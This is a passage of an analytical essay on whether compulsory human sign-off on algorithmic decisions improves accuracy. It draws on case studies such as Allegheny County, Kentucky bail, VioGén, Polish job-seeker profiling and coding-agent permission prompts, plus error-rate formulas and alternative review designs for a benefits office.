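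Much of the other research concerns race. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data for 2016 to 2018, relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

Part of that contrast arises because relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more children of both races. Fogliato and colleagues removed this difference by holding the overall number of investigations constant. Relying on the tool alone would then have led to investigations of 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports, compared with 62% and 53% when staff used it. The gap was smaller with staff involved, but it was 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced. On these figures, staff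 kept the tool from widening the gap but did not narrow it.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period and reached a more favourable conclusion. In their data on 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019, the racial gap in investigations was initially 10.9 percentage points, and the tool's introduction reduced it by 3.3 points. The effect was concentrated among high-risk reports, where the default usually applied. Both missed cases and unnecessary investigations became less common for Black and white children. They disclosed in a 2023 draft that the county had contracted two of them, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, to build the tool, which is a reason to treat the results with caution but not to dismiss them. They also counted a case as missed or unnecessary according to whether the child was later removed from home, and the removal may itself have been a mistake.

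These evaluations compare staff who had the tool and the default with staff who had neither, so they can't show whether families would have been better off if supervisors had overridden the default more or less often.

A pending lawsuit may test one of the county's safeguards. The county says investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot affect what happens after the decision to investigate. According to the advocacy group NCCPR (2026), lawyers for a disabled couple whose child the county removed say a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." A federal judge has refused to dismiss the suit, but that ruling does not establish that the caseworker said this.

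### Kentucky's bail scores

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. A judge who wanted to require money bail had to give a reason.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their earlier habits. Having to give a reason evidently did not stop them from overriding the default.

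Alex Albright studied the same law in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). As Cheng and Chouldechova summarise the results, judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with a larger white population also more often followed the recommendation to release low-risk defendants. Racial disparities grew as a result, even though the policy recommended the same treatment for Black and white defendants with the same risk level.

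Kentucky's judges exercised discretion, but more overrides did not mean fairer decisions. In Allegheny County, by contrast, Fogliato and colleagues found no evidence that staff were more willing to override the score for one race than another. A benefits office that calculated a single override rate for all claimants would miss a pattern like Kentucky's.

### Spain's VioGén

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer answers a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much protection she receives. Officers could raise this level but not lower it.

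*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas Foundation, reported that officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases. So if VioGén had set the level too low in 10% of cases, officers would have corrected at most half of those errors. They could not lower levels that were too high. As in Allegheny County, this rule reflects a judgement that failing to protect someone is worse than protecting someone who does not need it. But Allegheny's supervisors can also lower the level of intervention, so they can deal with false alarms.

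The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that VioGén had rated 55 of the women in a judicial review of 98 killings at negligible or low risk. Officers may have needed to raise these ratings. The figure does not show how often the software was wrong overall, because a system that assesses very large numbers of women will give low ratings to some who are later killed. It also does not show whether officers had evidence at the time that should have led them to raise the ratings.

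### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

The Polish algorithm for sorting job seekers had the lowest override rate of these public systems. An adviser interviewed each job seeker and entered the answers, and the software assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could get, and people with the third profile were eligible for very little.

*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that advisers changed the profile the algorithm had assigned in 0.58% of cases. If the algorithm assigned the wrong profile to even 5% of people, the advisers' changes corrected at most 12% of its mistakes.

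Advisers may also have corrected some profiles by changing the answers they had typed in and running the calculation again, which the log would not have shown as an override. A benefits office with the same arrangement should therefore record changes to the AI's inputs as well as to its recommendations.

Accounts of the system attribute the low override rate to a lack of time, fear of what supervisors would say and a belief that the computer was objective. The EDPS observed that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, which supports the second explanation. Advisers had met the job seeker and so had information the algorithm lacked, but this was of little use if they expected trouble for acting on it.

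### Nominal sign-off at Cigna and Uber

Other disputes are about whether anyone reviewed the decision at all. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, after reports that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. They alleged that the doctors had signed refusals without examining patients' files, although their insurance plans promised a medical review. In March 2025 the federal court dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The court considered only whether the allegations were legally sufficient, so its ruling did not establish that the doctors' review was nominal. Cigna disputes that description of its process.

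In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, and held that the dismissals were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. In a parallel case, it applied Article 22 to some automated decisions by Uber's competitor Ola about its drivers.

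The Uber ruling concerns the process. It does not mean that the software was wrong about the drivers, or that staff would have reached a different answer if they had reviewed the cases more carefully.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, may ask the user for permission before changing a file or running a command. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe the risk of "approval fatigue", in which frequent prompts lead people to approve by reflex. They recommend blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and asking a person only about the rest.

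Anthropic reported in a March 2026 article on the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code, that users approve 93% of permission prompts and reject the other 7%. Anthropic cannot tell from this 7% override rate whether users are careful or inattentive unless it also knows how many of the approved actions were mistakes.

Another of Anthropic's publications, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), shows how behaviour differs with experience:

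| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking for approval, but they also interrupt it more. In Baum and Laux's terms, they act less as a gate and more as a switch. This may be a sensible use of their attention, because they can watch the work and step in when it goes wrong instead of approving each routine command. But an interruption may only add an instruction, and it can come too late to stop the agent from deleting something important.

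The figures also compare different groups of people. Users who distrust the agent may give up early, which would leave the experienced users more trusting as a group, so the difference may not show how any individual changes with practice.

### What the reviewers in Allegheny County had

| Case | What an override required | How often reviewers overrode | Evidence that they exercised judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
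| Allegheny County, default to investigate | A supervisor's decision | 39% (2016–2018) | Good for scores that were too low, weak for wrongly triggered defaults |
| Kentucky | A reason | Often, and unevenly by race | They used discretion, but disparities grew |
| VioGén | Officers could only raise the level | 5% (reported in 2022) | Unclear |
| Poland | A change to the profile, which some managers discouraged | 0.58% (reported in 2015) | Little |
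| Cigna | Not established | Unknown | In dispute |
| Uber | Not established | Unknown | The court found the review largely symbolic |
| Claude Code | Rejecting a prompt | 7% (reported in 2026) | Unclear |

Allegheny's staff had their own information, including the phone call and the original records, and enough time to use it. Just as importantly, supervisors overrode the default so often that disagreeing with it was a normal part of the job. Polish advisers also had their own information, but they had less time and more reason to fear the consequences of using it. If Cigna's doctors reviewed files at the reported speed, they could not have used whatever information the files contained.

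Rittenhouse and colleagues say that Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to families after making their recommendations, so they had little chance to improve. Feedback therefore does not explain what set Allegheny apart. Authority alone does not explain it either, since Kentucky's judges had more independence than a call screener and used it in ways that increased disparities.

Only Allegheny County had a fault that let researchers compare wrong recommendations with corrected ones, which weakens the comparison. Spanish police officers might have done equally well in such a test. The county also allowed outside researchers to study its data and observe its staff, and an organisation that does this may be better run in other respects.

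The benefits office could run a similar test whenever it finds a fault in its AI. It could use its log to find the affected claims, put them through the corrected version, and count how often caseworkers had overridden the wrong recommendations. Unlike planted errors, these would be mistakes the AI really made, in claims that caseworkers believed were real.

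## Does a compulsory human decision improve outcomes?

Requiring a person to decide every case makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers remove more errors than they add. Suppose the benefits office's AI is wrong on 5% of 1,000 claims, and a caseworker catches 60% of its mistakes. She corrects 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and lets 20 through. If she also overrides 2% of the 950 correct ones, she adds 19 errors, for a total of 39. If she overrides 4% of them, she adds 38, for a total of 58, which is more than the 50 errors the office would have made by issuing the AI's recommendations unread.

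Suppose an AI makes the wrong decision in a share *e* of cases, and a human reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but wrongly overrides a share *f* of the AI's correct decisions. The final error rate is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, so review reduces errors only if *f* is less than *ec*/(1 − *e*). This limit falls quickly as the AI improves, even if the reviewer still catches 60% of its mistakes.

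| AI error rate | Mistakes she catches per 1,000 claims | False override rate above which review adds errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.06% |

The real limit is probably lower still for an accurate AI, because people tend to check less when they have a better one.

The formula assumes that every override of a wrong recommendation corrects it, which may not hold if the caseworker has to work out an amount. If she reached the right figure for only half of the 30 errors she caught, the total in the first example would rise from 39 errors to 54, which is more than the AI made alone.

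An office can find out whether review reduces errors by re-examining a random sample of overrides, without knowing *e*, *c* or *f*. This works because the final decision differs from the AI's recommendation only where a caseworker overrode it. For grant-or-refuse decisions, review removes more errors than it adds if more than half of the overrides are right. In the first example 61% are right, and in the second 44%. If an independent team checked 100 overrides and found 61 right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 70%.

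The threshold changes if some errors are worse than others. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, overriding refusals is worthwhile when more than one in six overrides is right.

### People, AI and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as they must when a human decision is compulsory.

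Hedges' *g* expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is demanding because an office may not know in advance whether people or the AI will do better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46 compared with people alone), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

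One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Offices often buy an AI because it is better than their staff at a task. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, human reviewers would add least on those tasks.

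Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI in an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether adding a person to the AI helped. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

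*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, made more accurate bail decisions than would have resulted from automatically following an AI tool's recommendations. This was partly because the tool would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended. The study randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the tool's risk score and its recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Seeing them did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have been worse. Requiring a human decision was therefore justified here, although the tool seems to have contributed little.

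### What the medical studies tested

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic AI with generalist physicians. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the AI was right in 83.2% of 304 complex cases, against 36.1% for physicians who could consult reference materials. In 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. Neither comparison tested physicians reviewing the AI's diagnoses. Physicians who could diagnose only 36% of the complex cases might still recognise some of the AI's mistakes, or they might override many of its correct answers.

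*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should test whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. A hospital can use that comparison to decide whether to give its physicians the AI, but to decide whether to require their approval, it needs to compare physicians using the AI with the AI alone.

Several trials included all three.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
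|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50 physicians (2024) | 74% | 76% | 16 points above physicians without AI |
| Everett and colleagues, 70 physicians (2025) | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |

The first row comes from a trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, in which physicians could use GPT-4 as they liked. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve on this approach with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with the physician's and pointed out where they disagreed. This largely closed the gap with the AI alone, which still had the highest average. The AI's lead was not statistically significant and was based on only 30 AI answers.

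In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that had originally gone to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out appropriate steps that the AI suggested. Their own plans combined with all of the AI's suggestions would have scored higher than either alone, so each had noticed things that the other missed.

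The same study found that more than 80% of potentially severe errors across the AI systems tested were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. An approval screen handles omissions badly because a reviewer who only approves or rejects the AI's proposals isn't shown what the AI left out.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google, 2025) came closest to testing a compulsory sign-off. An AI interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and drafted a diagnosis and a plan. Nothing could go to the patient until an experienced physician had edited and approved it. The physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in about 22%.

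Physicians also reviewed drafts by less experienced colleagues under the same rules, and their edits improved 20% of those drafts. Independent raters had judged the colleagues' diagnoses worse than the AI's, so reviewers had more to correct, as the formula would predict. The result is still a weak basis for abolishing sign-off. The edits did less damage to treatment plans than to diagnoses, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do because the set-up was unfamiliar. Reviewing the AI's work also took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation had in an earlier study, which is a benefit if the alternative is having no AI.

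### False security and the moral crumple zone

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm even where it leaves accuracy unchanged. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use.

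Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing if they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. If the court doubted that the score would improve sentences, he argues, it should have kept the score away from judges instead of relying on them to discount it.

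Green also argues that oversight moves blame from the people who chose a system to the staff who operate it. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The companies behind the technology also blamed the officers.

The first part of Green's argument is too strong as a general rule. He acknowledges that Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their tool's errors, and the Dane County judge did better than the algorithm. The second part does not depend on the first, because managers can shift blame onto a competent reviewer as easily as onto a careless one. But cases like Detroit do not show how many agencies would have rejected a tool if they could not have promised human oversight.

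Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, had already described this kind of blame-shifting. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers reported "human error". The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

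Elish applies the idea to the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's safety driver then faced possible criminal charges. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision.

An audit log can create a moral crumple zone in the benefits office. It puts a caseworker's name beside every wrongful refusal, so an investigator will find her sooner than the manager who set a target of 120 claims a day. The log should also record each change to targets, settings and AI versions, with the name of the person who approved it, so that these wider causes are as easy to trace.

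### What average accuracy leaves out

There are good reasons to make a person responsible for an AI's decisions, but that person does not have to approve every case beforehand. Supporters of a compulsory human decision can argue that it serves purposes besides accuracy. Somebody has to answer for a refusal, and an office can question, retrain or dismiss an official. A claimant can also ask an official for reasons and offer new evidence. However, the head of the office can answer for the AI's performance, and an appeals officer can hear the evidence, provided that she has the power to change the outcome.

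The argument that some decisions require value judgements is harder to answer. If a claimant misses a deadline because her mother has died, and the rules excuse lateness for "good cause", whether her reason qualifies depends partly on what the office owes her. Experiments that mark answers as right or wrong provide little evidence about who should decide this. Green agrees that ambiguous or conflicting goals call for human discretion. But the argument applies only to decisions that involve such judgements, not to tasks like reading the income on a payslip.

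Average accuracy can also hide rare or new failures. Suppose an employer changes its payslips and the AI misreads all 30 claims from that employer's staff, in a month when the office handles 10,000. The overall error rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points. A team that checks a random 2% of claims has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one of the 30. If a person decides every claim, caseworkers see all 30, and one who notices the problem can report it. This advantage depends on somebody noticing, and if one caseworker misses the error, others may too.

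Wu and colleagues write that reviewing samples cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures, and that case-by-case oversight does not scale and is too mentally demanding to sustain when an AI produces many recommendations. They favour systematic tests with deliberately varied cases, and a second AI as an auditor. Such tests can find a failure before it affects anyone, but only if their designers thought to include that kind of case.

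### Alternatives to reviewing every case

The office could replace compulsory review with one of three narrower arrangements, or test its review process before relying on it.

| Arrangement | Access rights | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Review by risk tier | An issuing program may finalise low-risk claims, and only caseworkers may finalise the rest | The tier, the facts that determined it and the version of the rule |
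| Sampling | An issuing program may finalise claims, and reviewers may reopen them | Every decision, and proof that the server chose the sample at random |
| Review on appeal | An issuing program may finalise claims, and an appeals officer may reverse them | The evidence and reasons behind each decision, in a form the claimant can use |
| Testing beforehand | Test accounts may decide claims but cannot issue letters | Who saw the AI's recommendation, each person's answer and the independently established right answer |

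The first three would give a program a right that the office has so far reserved for people. In the EU, the office would also need to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, so it might have to wait for a change in the law.

Tiers concentrate staff time on the claims where it is most useful, if the office can identify them. The radiologist Pranav Rajpurkar's team found that an AI outperformed most of 227 radiologists, whose average accuracy did not improve with its help. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he proposes letting the AI read the X-rays it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians. If the office did this with benefit claims, no caseworker would review the mistakes the program was confident about. Green suggests sorting by type of decision instead, and relying mainly on an algorithm only where it has proved trustworthy and the decision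 needs little discretion. The office could let the program grant straightforward claims and leave every refusal to a caseworker.

Sampling is the best of the three for measuring the AI's error rate, because the sample includes decisions that nobody complained about. It doesn't help a family outside the sample unless the office uses the findings to look for similar claims. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, even a perfect appeals officer can correct only 10% of wrongful refusals. People who are ill or cannot read the refusal letter may be the least likely to appeal.

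Testing can show whether compulsory review is worth keeping. Green wants agencies to publish evidence that people can oversee an algorithm, and to obtain public approval, before adopting the algorithm. He would start with experiments on members of the public, repeat them with the staff who will do the work, and monitor overrides after launch. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU AI Act was a proposal, recommended making randomised trials of oversight part of the approval process for high-risk systems. It added that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if human oversight cannot prevent its biases.

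The benefits office could adapt the Dane County design by running the AI on every test claim but showing its recommendation to caseworkers for only a random half. It could then compare the decisions of caseworkers alone, the AI alone and both together. The Dane County data do not show what people given cash bail would have done if the judge had released them without it. Refused benefits claims are easier to assess, because an independent team can usually work out from the documents whether the claimant was eligible.
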